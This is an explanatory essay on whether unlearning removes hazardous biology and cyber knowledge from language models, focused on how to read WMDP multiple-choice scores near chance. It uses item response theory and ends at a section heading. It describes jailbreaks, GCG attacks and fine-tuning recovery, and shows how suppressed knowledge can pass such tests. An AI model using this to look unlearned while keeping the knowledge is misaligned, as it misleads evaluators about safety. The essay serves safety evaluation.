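# Judging whether unlearning removed hazardous knowledge when multiple-choice scores are near chance

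## Unlearning, hazardous-knowledge tests and the meaning of chance

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Much of the work on unlearning in large language models concerns safety. A model trained on a large share of the public scientific literature may have learned facts that would help someone prepare a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and its developer may want to remove those facts before releasing it. To check whether they are gone, researchers usually give the model a multiple-choice test on the subject. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so they treat a drop to about 25% as success.

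### Removal and suppression

Developers usually guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, but the model keeps the hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *The WMDP Benchmark* that attackers can get round this training with specially designed prompts, called jailbreaks. Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but an attacker who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of new examples) may put the information back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning just before serving the model to customers, so that even a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful.

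Unlearning also prevents defenders from getting the knowledge from the model. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

This case for unlearning holds only if the method removes the knowledge rather than suppressing it. A model with suppressed knowledge still holds it but no longer shows it. The Center for AI Safety, which led the work on the benchmark, drew the same contrast in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, saying that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse, while unlearning removes the knowledge altogether. Whether a particular method does so has to be tested, even if the method is called "unlearning". The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because people who download them can probe and retrain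 them without limit.

### Removing documents and removing capabilities

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) recounts that unlearning began with the narrower aim of removing the influence of specific training data without retraining the whole model. For instance, a person might demand that a company delete his records and everything its model had learned from them. After successful unlearning, the model should behave like one trained on the same data without those records. Retraining a large language model to guarantee this is usually infeasible, so researchers rely on benchmark scores instead.

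A model may have assembled its hazardous knowledge from thousands of papers, textbooks and forum posts, and deleting the influence of any one of them would change little. Unlearning therefore targets a capability here rather than individual records. So Li and colleagues give the unlearning method a sample of texts on the hazardous subject, withhold the exam questions, and expect the forgetting to extend to the whole subject.

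*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) makes the same division and notes that it affects what an unlearned model can be compared with. Benchmarks for removing particular data, such as TOFU, which uses fictitious personal profiles, first fine-tune a model on the material to be forgotten. The model from before fine-tuning shows how a model performs without having learned that material. Benchmarks for hazardous knowledge test what the model learned in its ordinary training, which is closer to the real problem, but they provide no version of the model without that knowledge for comparison.

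### The main families of method

Most unlearning methods use a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents the knowledge to keep. Training minimises the sum of a forget loss and a weighted retain loss, and the methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Fan and colleagues sort twelve of these methods into three families.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the texts in the forget set less probable, and it often goes so far that the model collapses. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version that treats those texts as dispreferred answers and makes weaker updates as their probability falls below what the original model assigned them.

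Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a hazardous text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the activation at a chosen layer and a fixed random vector scaled up by a large constant. Minimising this loss makes the activations on hazardous text so large that later layers can no longer process them. The retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia close to their original values.

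Rejection methods train the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or a refusal. A related method, ELM, trains the model to imitate the answers of a reference model prompted to respond as a novice in the subject.

These methods give different reasons to expect that the knowledge is removed. A rejection method trains the model to give a specified response, but its loss does not require the knowledge to disappear. RMU disrupts the processing of hazardous text, but it changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Gradient ascent and NPO make the hazardous texts improbable without specifying what should replace them, so they can damage the model more generally.

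### The WMDP benchmark

The standard benchmark in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI and a consortium of academics, technical consultants and industry partners. It has 3,668 four-option questions in three parts and cost more than $200,000 to build.

The biology part has 1,273 questions, on subjects such as virology, the history of biological weapons and research that makes pathogens more transmissible. The cybersecurity part is the largest, with 1,987 questions. About 1,240 of these concern finding weaknesses and building tools to exploit them, and many require the model to read code or network data, so they test skill as well as recall. The chemistry part has 408 questions, which range from general properties of dangerous substances to their purchase, synthesis and use. Li and colleagues measured chemistry knowledge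 but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

WMDP is called a proxy because its questions test knowledge that is a precursor to the most dangerous facts, closely related to them or a component of them. A public list of questions about the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. A WMDP score therefore indicates whether a model has the dangerous knowledge only to the extent that the two kinds of knowledge go together. The WMDP paper offers some evidence that they do, based on questions withheld from publication.

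They also think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Most of the safety argument therefore rests on low scores, which are the hardest to interpret.

The Center for AI Safety announced a first release of the benchmark with 4,157 questions, but the present version has 3,668. The copy in Inspect Evals, a library of tests that the UK government maintains, also has 3,668. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, and some results in the paper by Li and colleagues, including their test of whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, still come from the first release.

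### Three ways to mark an answer

A harmless invented question shows the format. The model receives a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, and then:

> What gives a plain meringue its volume?
> A. Melted butter
> B. Beaten egg white
> C. Wheat flour
> D. Cold milk
> Answer:

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest marking rule compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and takes the most probable as the answer. Li and colleagues mark WMDP this way. The rule always produces an answer, whatever the model would have written on its own. If a stray symbol had a probability of 90% and the correct letter, B, had only 0.02%, the model's answer would still be marked correct as long as A, C and D were less probable than B.

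A second rule drops the letters. The software gives the model only the question and computes the probability of each option's full wording. Every additional token multiplies in another number below one, which would penalize long options, so the usual score is the average log-probability per token. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) defines the score this way, and *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) uses the equivalent geometric mean. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes a remaining problem, which is that the score measures the probability of a particular wording rather than of the idea it expresses. The probability of one idea is divided among "beaten egg white", "whisked egg whites" and every other way of putting it. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares several corrections, including one for how probable an option is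 without the question. The choice of length adjustment is partly arbitrary and affects how models rank, according to *In Case You Missed It* (2024).

Under the third rule, the model writes an answer and software extracts the chosen option from the text. This is closest to how people use a chatbot, but the examiner must decide how to score refusals and gibberish. If they count as wrong, a model that refuses every question scores 0%, even though it might score 25% under the letter rule.

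Scoring a model by its first token can give a very different result from scoring its written answer, even when nobody has tried to make the model unlearn anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) used both methods to score four small chat models on MMLU, a broad four-option exam of academic subjects. Mistral-7B scored 53.2% by the first token and 53.6% by its written answers, while Gemma-7B scored 30.2% and 50.8%. Gemma's first-token score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and on its own would suggest that the model knew very little of the material. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token probabilities often fail to match what such models write, and cites earlier work showing that models favour the letter A whatever the question. These models are old, and the gap would need to be measured again for a current one, but a low first-token score after unlearning can still result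 from the scoring method rather than a loss of knowledge.

### Chance level and chance-corrected accuracy

Chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, 25% with four options. Because a model that knows nothing still earns a quarter of the marks, raw accuracy overstates knowledge, and researchers often rescale it. If A is accuracy as a fraction, chance-corrected accuracy is

(A − 0.25) / 0.75,

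which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect paper. The formula follows from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives the formula.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Corrected for chance, its score fell from (0.637 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.52, to 0.08.

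| Part of WMDP | Accuracy before RMU | Accuracy after RMU | Corrected before | Corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a corrected score of 0.08 means that it still knows about 105 of the 1,273 biology answers. But it would also get 31.2%, and therefore the same corrected score, if it knew no answer outright but could rule out one wrong option on about three-quarters of the questions. Atil and colleagues, who apply the correction to both WMDP and MMLU, also limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 20%, which would otherwise be corrected to −0.07, then becomes 0, the same as a score exactly at chance.

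### Four explanations of a score of 26%

Suppose an unlearned model scores 26% on the biology questions, a corrected score of 0.01. The developer hopes this reflects ignorance, meaning that the model has lost the facts and is guessing. Suppression would produce the same score if the model still had the facts but inflated activations or a trained refusal kept them from affecting which of the four letters it chose.

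A broken model would also score near chance. If the damage led it to choose D on every question, its accuracy would equal the share of questions whose correct answer is D, which is about a quarter when the answers are evenly spread. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model unlearned with NPO and another unlearned with RMU chose the same wrong letter, so accuracy counts both simply as wrong. When asked to answer in their own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced a sentence that did not address the question. The NPO model's scores for all four letters had dropped to similarly low values, well below its scores for the tokens in its malformed output. The RMU model's scores stayed closer to the original pattern, but ranked the options in a different order.

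The remaining possibility is that the exam fails to measure what the model knows. The questions may be too hard for a model with patchy knowledge, or the marking rule may miss answers that the model would have written correctly. Guessing also puts a floor under the scores. Psychometricians describe this floor with a guessing parameter, the probability that a test-taker of very low ability answers a question correctly. Near the floor, a model with a little knowledge and a model with none get almost the same score. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored only 19 percentage points above the floor on the cybersecurity questions.

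## The case for treating near-chance accuracy as removal

The argument for reading a score of 26% as removal is that recognising an answer is usually easier than producing it. A cook who cannot say what gives a meringue its volume may still pick "beaten egg white" from a list of four. Similarly, a model has to rank the right answer above everything else it could write to produce it unaided, but only above three alternatives to choose it from a list. A model that fails to recognise an answer should therefore be unable to produce it.

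Chance-corrected accuracy then puts an upper limit on the share of questions that an attacker could get the model to answer in its own words. If the model picks the right option on all of those questions and guesses on the rest, its corrected score equals that share, apart from sampling error. If it also recognises some answers that it could not have produced, the score is higher. The corrected score is about 8% for Zephyr-7B on the biology questions after RMU, and about 1% for a model with 26% raw accuracy. On this argument the test errs on the safe side, because it overstates what the model could tell anyone.

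The letter rule also works around refusals, since a model that declines to answer in conversation can still score well under it. Li and colleagues chose this kind of test with an attacker in mind who uses the model through a company's servers and receives only its text and the associated probabilities.

The test is also public and takes little compute or labor to run. Software can mark each question from a single next-token prediction, without a human or model as judge. Li and colleagues contrast the test with developers' own evaluations, which are private, mostly manual and limited to a few specific routes to harm. They also used a standard testing program to keep the prompts uniform, since language models are sensitive to wording.

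Multiple-choice tests take few resources to run, which matters because unlearning takes a lot of trial and error. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes in the training settings cause large swings in the result, and that settings tuned for one model or dataset often fail on another. Finding good settings took up to seven rounds, and a researcher has to score the model from each round. But a researcher who keeps the lowest-scoring model is selecting for a low score, whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

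### The evidence from 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, all of which newer ones have long since overtaken.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

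Biology scores fell by 32 to 45 percentage points, while scores on MMLU, the general academic exam, fell by two points at most. The MMLU result shows that the models could still read a four-option question and choose a letter. Zephyr-7B could also still hold a conversation. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated it 7.33 before RMU and 7.10 after. Three older methods left Zephyr-7B with a higher biology score (43.8% to 59.5%) and a lower MMLU score (40.7% to 51.2%) than RMU did. One of them, LLMU, also reduced the conversation rating to 1.00.

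An earlier version of the method, called CUT, reduced Zephyr-7B's scores to 29.3% in biology and 24.9% in cybersecurity. When Li and colleagues announced the benchmark on the Center for AI Safety's website, they said CUT reduced scores to "random chance". The cybersecurity score fits that description, but the biology score is somewhat higher, and in the paper they wrote "near random" instead. Blind guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts. All three biology scores in the table are above that range.

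CUT also lowered scores in subjects it was supposed to spare. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, although its score in college biology hardly changed. Yi-34B's score in computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Li and colleagues interpret such losses as a sign that the method removed too much. But the same losses would appear if CUT had disrupted the processing of any text resembling the forget set, even if the model had kept the knowledge.

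Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. Their main evidence comes from 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on these questions before and after RMU. Both times, its accuracy was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, so both scores fell after RMU.

This result addresses one serious worry, that a method might erase harmless facts related to a dangerous one but leave the dangerous one intact. But it comes from one small model, and with 122 questions a score near 30% has a standard error of about four points. The private questions were also written by the same process as the public ones. RMU's forget set for biology included the papers behind the public questions, and some of the private questions may rest on the same papers. Both sets also have four options per question, so if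 RMU had disabled the model's ability to answer four-option questions on hazardous subjects, both scores would have fallen together.

Li and colleagues accept that a model may hold more knowledge than its output probabilities reveal, so they also examined its activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. At each layer, they trained probes to identify the correct option on half the questions in each subject and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues infer that RMU does more than hide the information superficially. The result does count against the simplest kind of hiding, in which the answer is still easy to read from the activations and the model fails only at the last step of producing it. It cannot exclude knowledge stored in a form that a linear classifier would miss, or that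 a probe could not learn to find from about 640 biology questions.

They also attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model comply with a request. They used one question from each subject, without the answer options and reworded so that the original model refused to answer. The original model complied in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. This test is useful because it directly checks whether the model can be made to produce an answer, though it covers only two questions and one form of attack. The gibberish also slightly weakens the claim of removal, since a fluent model that had never learned virology would more likely write a vague or mistaken answer.

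### Use of the measure in 2026

Multiple-choice accuracy remains the usual measure of forgetting. Fan and colleagues tabulated how the developers of twelve unlearning methods had tested them. Seven of the methods were tested on WMDP, all using multiple-choice accuracy to measure forgetting, with no free-answer test.

Papers from 2026 continue the practice. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and retention by accuracy on MMLU. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) targets the same two parts of WMDP and also uses MMLU to check for side effects. *UnlearningSoup* uses WMDP as one of its three benchmarks and runs it on Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the models Li and colleagues used in 2024.

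Some researchers who use multiple-choice accuracy to measure unlearning have doubts about it. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues say that accuracy and similar statistics are often insufficient for a full assessment. Fan and colleagues go further and say that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success.

### Where the inference can fail

A low score indicates missing knowledge only if the model tries to answer, the questions sample the hazardous knowledge, and the unlearning did not disable the model's ability to answer in the multiple-choice format.

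The letter rule handles open refusals, but refusal training changes weights that the model also uses to rank the letters, so their order may or may not change. Fan and colleagues therefore think multiple-choice scores cannot fully reflect how well rejection methods work.

Researchers also use WMDP to test methods that openly rely on refusal. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes refusal rules that operate in the model's context, describes the benchmark as measuring whether a model "can be prevented from disclosing" dangerous information. That is reasonable to measure, but a model can pass with all its knowledge intact. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, point out that such methods typically leave the model's weights unchanged, so an attacker may still extract the information.

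Defenders can reply that a general failure to attempt questions would lower scores in every subject, whereas the models in the table above kept their MMLU scores. Zephyr-7B also kept its score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which cover a hazardous subject that RMU did not target. These results are good checks against general damage and a blanket refusal to answer exam questions, but they do not rule out a change that operates only on questions about viruses or exploits, which is the kind of change most unlearning methods aim for.

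The WMDP questions can be a poor sample of hazardous knowledge. Only the 122 private questions give direct evidence that unlearning removes the dangerous facts along with the proxy ones. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers, so a model may answer them from memory without understanding the subject. Li and colleagues also note that four-option questions may miss hazards that appear only when a model completes a long task. They warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

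The forget set included the question writers' papers, so the model could have forgotten more in the areas the exam covers than elsewhere. Withholding the exam questions from training was a real safeguard, but it doesn't rule this out, which makes it harder to judge whether the hazardous knowledge was removed. A better test would draw its questions from hazardous papers that weren't in the forget set.

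The most serious weakness in this argument is that multiple-choice questions test only whether a model can recognize the right answer. For a student or a model that has learned in the ordinary way, recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, because both draw on the same knowledge and recognition needs less of it. But unlearning alters the model directly, and it can break recognition without breaking production. In an extreme case, a model could be trained to choose a wrong letter whenever a four-option question mentions a virus. It would score below 25% on those questions, but its written answers might be as good as before.

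The limit on what an attacker could get also depends on the model doing no worse than guessing on the questions it cannot answer in its own words. Suppose an unlearned model could still write correct answers to 20% of the questions and picked the right option on all of them. It would score 26% overall if it got only 7.5% of the remaining questions right. Blind guessing would not produce a rate as low as 7.5% on a long test, but training that pushes the model away from correct answers could.

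Yang, Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of problem from gradient ascent and related methods, which rely on the assumption that making particular answer texts improbable removes the knowledge behind them. The lost probability may go to gibberish, an invented answer or the same fact in other words.

They propose to judge the presence of knowledge by what they call energy. If z is the raw score that the model gives to each possible next token v, and T is a constant, the energy is

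E = −T log Σ exp(z(v)/T),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Low energy is supposed to mean that the model has a confident answer ready, and high energy that it is choosing words more or less at random. The measure avoids dependence on four letters, but their own method trains the model to keep energy on the forget set apart from energy on the retain set. Energy measured after such training has the same weakness as a multiple-choice score after training that disabled the format.

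### High scores and low scores

Defenders of the test can accept these objections and still keep much of their position, because a high score after unlearning is sound evidence that the method failed, even if a low score is weak evidence that it worked.

After unlearning with SSD, one of the three older methods, Zephyr-7B scored 50.2% in biology, or about 639 correct answers. Blind guessing would give about 318, with a standard deviation of 15, so luck cannot explain the result. The model must still be using some information about the right answers when it chooses a letter. That information may not be hazardous knowledge, mainly because a model can answer some questions from clues in the wording and may have seen others in training, which is a risk with any public exam. Both make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so a developer misled by them would do some unnecessary work but would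 not release a dangerous model by mistake.

Removal and suppression can both produce low scores, so a low score is weaker evidence for removal than a high score is against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks a method is equally likely to have removed the knowledge, suppressed it or left it untouched. Suppose also that removal and suppression always bring the score down to chance, and that an untouched model always scores high. A high score would then rule out removal, while a low score would rule out only the untouched model and raise the probability of removal from one third to one half. Adding more questions of the same kind would not raise it further.

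Multiple-choice accuracy therefore works well as a first screen. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it was enough to reject all three older methods with very little effort. They suggest a similar use in policy, where models scoring above some threshold on WMDP would go on to fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. After unlearning, though, models with low scores need the fuller evaluation too, because they may still contain suppressed knowledge. Accuracy also doesn't justify ranking one method over another because it scores 27% rather than 29%, since the lower score may only mean more thorough suppression.

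## Why tests lose precision at the bottom of their range

A score near chance is hard to interpret even when a model suppresses nothing and handles the exam format normally. A class of six-year-olds and a class of twelve-year-olds would both average about 25% on a four-option university chemistry exam, although the twelve-year-olds know more chemistry. Educational testers call this a floor effect. Weak test-takers' scores cluster at the bottom of the range, so they no longer reflect differences in what the test-takers know.

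Item response theory (IRT) lets testers calculate how much precision an exam loses at the bottom of its range. It is a family of models that give the probability of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* dates it to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and credits much of its later development to Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service. When the test-taker is a language model that has undergone unlearning, ability means how well it knows the hazardous subject, as far as its answers show.

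### From one parameter to three

Ability, written θ, has no upper or lower limit. The simplest model gives each question a single property, its difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so the probability is 27% one unit below b and 4.7% three units below.

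Psychometricians also call this the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives a theorem showing that, among models that depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, it is the only one in which the number of right answers contains all the information the test provides about ability. A researcher who reports plain accuracy therefore assumes, usually without noticing, that every question separates weak from strong test-takers equally well.

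Real questions differ in this respect. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, cites data on five tests and 3,805 people. The correlation between a single question and the total score averaged about 0.5, but it ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67 even after he set aside the highest and lowest 5% of questions. Sampling error could explain only a small part of that spread. The two-parameter model allows for it with a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises around b:

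P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

In both models the probability of a right answer falls towards zero as ability falls. That is wrong for multiple-choice questions, which even very weak test-takers sometimes get right. The three-parameter model adds the guessing parameter c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve now levels off at c instead of zero. With c = 0.25, a test-taker at θ = b has a 62.5% chance of a right answer, halfway between 25% and 100%. (Birnbaum also multiplies a by 1.7, which brings the curve within 0.01 of the older one based on the normal distribution. The formulas here leave that constant out.)

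Birnbaum motivates the formula with a "highly schematized psychological hypothesis" that the test-taker knows the answer with a probability k that depends on ability, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability c. The probability of a correct answer is then P = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives k = (P − c)/(1 − c), which is chance-corrected accuracy when c = 0.25.

Birnbaum also points out that a question does not measure ability if test-takers of every ability answer it equally well. The three-parameter curve is almost flat far below b, so a hard multiple-choice question barely distinguishes between weak test-takers of different abilities.

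### What a right answer is worth

Test information puts a number on this. For one question it is

I = (P′)² / (PQ)

where P′ is the slope of the curve at the test-taker's ability and Q = 1 − P. The numerator grows with the effect of ability on the answer, and the denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total.

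For the three-parameter model the slope is P′ = a(1 − c)k(1 − k). Since Q = (1 − c)(1 − k), this simplifies to P′ = aQk. Squaring it and dividing by PQ gives

I = a² (Q/P) ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

The last factor is k². Near the floor, Q/P is about 3 for a four-option question, so information falls in proportion to k². If c were zero, the formula would reduce to a²PQ, which falls only in proportion to k when k is small. When the share of known answers halves, a four-option question therefore loses about three-quarters of its information, compared with half for a question without options.

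Tests lose precision at the bottom of their range because a weak test-taker's right answers are mostly luck. For example, on questions with a = 1, a model three units below b can answer 4.7% without guessing, and a model five units below can answer 0.7%. If the questions had no options and neither model ever guessed correctly, a right answer would be 7.1 times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one. With four options, their chances of a right answer are 28.6% and 25.5%, a ratio of only 1.12, so a right answer gives almost no evidence of which model produced it. About 83% of the stronger model's right answers are lucky guesses, as are 97% of the weaker model's.

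Wrong answers do not make up for this, because a wrong answer is 0.96 times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one whether or not the question has answer options.

### Precision on a 1,273-question exam

For simple arithmetic, suppose all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP have the same difficulty b, with a = 1 and c = 0.25. The right-hand column shows what the standard error would be if guessing never succeeded.

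| Ability | Expected accuracy, four options | Standard error of θ, c = 0.25 | Standard error of θ, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = b | 62.5% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| θ = b − 3 | 28.6% | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| θ = b − 5 | 25.5% | 2.45 | 0.34 |

Guessing adds very little to the standard error for a test-taker in the middle of the range, but five units lower it makes the standard error seven times as large. A standard error of 2.45 is so large that the exam hardly places the model. The formula is also only a rough guide there, because it holds well only when information is plentiful. Adding questions reduces the error slowly. Bringing it down to 0.5 at that ability would take about 30,600 four-option questions, or about 600 questions that nobody could guess.

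A score near chance can still give an upper bound on a model's ability. A model two units below b would average 33.9% on this exam, so a score of 25.5% is good evidence that a model is weaker than that, though it doesn't show how much weaker.

A developer could object that these differences are too small to matter, because a model that knows 0.7% of the answers and one that knows 4.7% have both lost nearly everything. Measured by the share of answers known, the exam is about as precise at the bottom of its range as anywhere else, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points at θ = b − 5 and 1.8 at θ = b.

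That reply is fair only if the concern is limited to these questions, asked in this way. A developer uses the exam as a sample to predict how the model will do on other questions about the subject, including easier ones. The models three and five units below b differ by only 3 points on this exam, but they would score 62.5% and 33.9% on an exam with questions three units easier. A small gap near chance can therefore be large on questions closer to what the models know.

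The example overstates the loss of precision because it assumes that all the questions are equally hard. If 127 of them, about a tenth, were three units easier than the rest, the standard error would fall from 0.37 to 0.20 at b − 3, and from 2.45 to 0.52 at b − 5. The easier questions would supply three-quarters of the information at b − 3. Achieving these lower standard errors would require giving correct answers to easy questions more weight than correct answers to hard ones. Plain accuracy weights them equally, so the standard error at b − 3 would be about 0.26.

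The example is optimistic in another respect, because it assumes what psychometricians call local independence: once ability is fixed, the answer to one question has no bearing on the answer to another. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that questions with shared context can violate this assumption. Many of the WMDP biology questions come from the same papers, so a model may know or miss several of them together. The 1,273 questions would then provide less information than 1,273 independent ones.

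### Papers with no finite ability estimate

At the very bottom, the usual method of estimating ability stops working. When the questions are identical, as Birnbaum shows, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. The most likely ability is then the one whose expected accuracy equals the accuracy observed. Solving the three-parameter formula for θ gives

θ = b + (1/a) ln(k / (1 − k))

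with k now calculated from the observed accuracy. The logarithm exists only if k is above zero, which requires an accuracy above 25%. At 25% or less, lowering θ always makes the observed paper more probable or leaves it equally so, and the estimate runs off to minus infinity.

On the biology exam, a score of 318 or lower has no finite estimate. A model that guesses every answer averages 318.25, so about half of its scores have no finite estimate. Just above 318, the estimate is finite but very unstable. A score of 319 puts the model 7.1 units below b, and a score of 325 puts it 4.9 units below. Those six extra right answers raise the estimate by more than two units, whereas six more near the middle of the range would raise it by about 0.03.

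As Choi (2026) explains in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, this theory places total ignorance at minus infinity, which test-takers approach but never reach. An infinite estimate might therefore seem right for a model that has lost everything. Choi proposes a scale on which total ignorance is an ordinary point with the value zero. But he accepts that no statistical model can distinguish between test-takers whose data are identical, and the new scale did not improve measurement in three simulations.

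A missing estimate is also weak evidence of ignorance. The model five units below b still knows some answers, but it would get 318 or fewer right on about 35% of its attempts at the test, compared with 51% for the pure guesser. The guesser is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as that model to score that low.

Most software avoids the problem by adding something to the data. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimator with a correction term that keeps values finite at the extremes. Another common remedy is a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely before the model has answered anything. If an examiner assumes a normal distribution centred on b with a standard deviation of 1, a biology test with 318 right answers gives a most likely ability 3.4 units below b. With a standard deviation of 2, the same answers give 4.1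 units below b. Anyone who reads an ability estimate for a model at the floor therefore needs to know how the software produced it.

### The lower asymptote

All these figures use c = 0.25, and estimates near the floor depend heavily on that choice. With a = 1, a score of 26% places a model 4.3 units below b if c is 0.25, but only 2.5 units below if c is 0.20. If c is 0.26, there is no finite estimate.

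The hardest of the three parameters to estimate is c, because only test-takers far below a question's difficulty show where its curve levels off. For example, a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25 has nearly the same curve above θ = 0 as one with a = 0.92, b = −0.52 and c = 0. The predicted chances of a correct answer differ by less than one percentage point for every ability from 0 to 3, but at θ = −3 they are 28.6% and 9.3%. An examiner whose test-takers all have abilities between 0 and 3 could collect thousands of answers and still not know which curve is right.

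*On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) describes two researchers who analyse the same test with different versions of the three-parameter model and reach opposite conclusions about whether students guess.

Testers often fix c by hand for this reason. Sharpnack and Lo (2026), in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, did so for the practice version of the Duolingo English Test, citing Lord's work on the difficulty of estimating c and ability together. In one task, test takers see a string of letters and decide whether it is a real English word. Sharpnack and Lo tried different values of c and measured how well each predicted answers to questions held out from the fit. With c for invented words set to zero, raising c for real words from 0.1 to 0.4 changed the prediction error only from 0.5134 to 0.5145.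 A shortage of answers doesn't explain this small change, since their data covered more than 3,000 questions and over a million responses.

Calibrating questions on language models raises the same difficulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a model with four parameters per question to answers from 114 language models. They fixed c at one over the number of options while estimating each model's ability, then let c vary. Li, Tang and colleagues estimated c from the answers of more than 3,000 language models, but left out the weakest 0.1% because their answers made the estimates unstable. This exclusion is sensible for a leaderboard but awkward for unlearning, because it removes the models most like a successfully unlearned one.

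Even a good estimate of c may not measure guessing. *The 3PL model (3PLM)* gives the usual textbook account, in which c is 0.25 for someone who picks among four options at random. Birnbaum wrote, more cautiously, that the formula's fit to the data does not depend on the guessing explanation. De Ayala (2022), in *The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, mentions inattention and fatigue, which can lead people to give unexpected answers on a personality questionnaire, where there is nothing to guess.

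With language models, c can also fall below chance. Land and Bikel note that this happens when models systematically favour a wrong option. People show a similar pattern on the Duolingo word task. Chance on that task is 0.5, but the values of c that predicted best were 0.1 for real words and 0 for invented ones. The evidence for those values is weak because the fit depends little on c, and an earlier analysis with a different aim favoured 0.5 for invented words.

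Under the letter rule, a language model does not guess randomly, because the same prompt produces the same ranking of letters every time. If it always ranks A highest, it gets every question right where A is correct and every other question wrong, so no single question has a guessing probability of 0.25. Changing the order of the options would change which questions the model gets right.

Wright (1995), in *A Critique of 3-PL IRT Estimation*, objected that the three-parameter model treats guessing as a property of the question, c, and applies it to everyone who takes the question, "whether they guess or not". He preferred to find the few people who had made lucky guesses and deal with them individually. His objection is especially strong for unlearned models, because behaviour at the floor clearly depends on the model taking the test. One unlearning method may leave a model that always chooses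 the same letter, and another may leave one that avoids the right answer. A value of c from ordinary weak models would be wrong for both, and the error would be largest near the floor.

### How educational tests deal with floors

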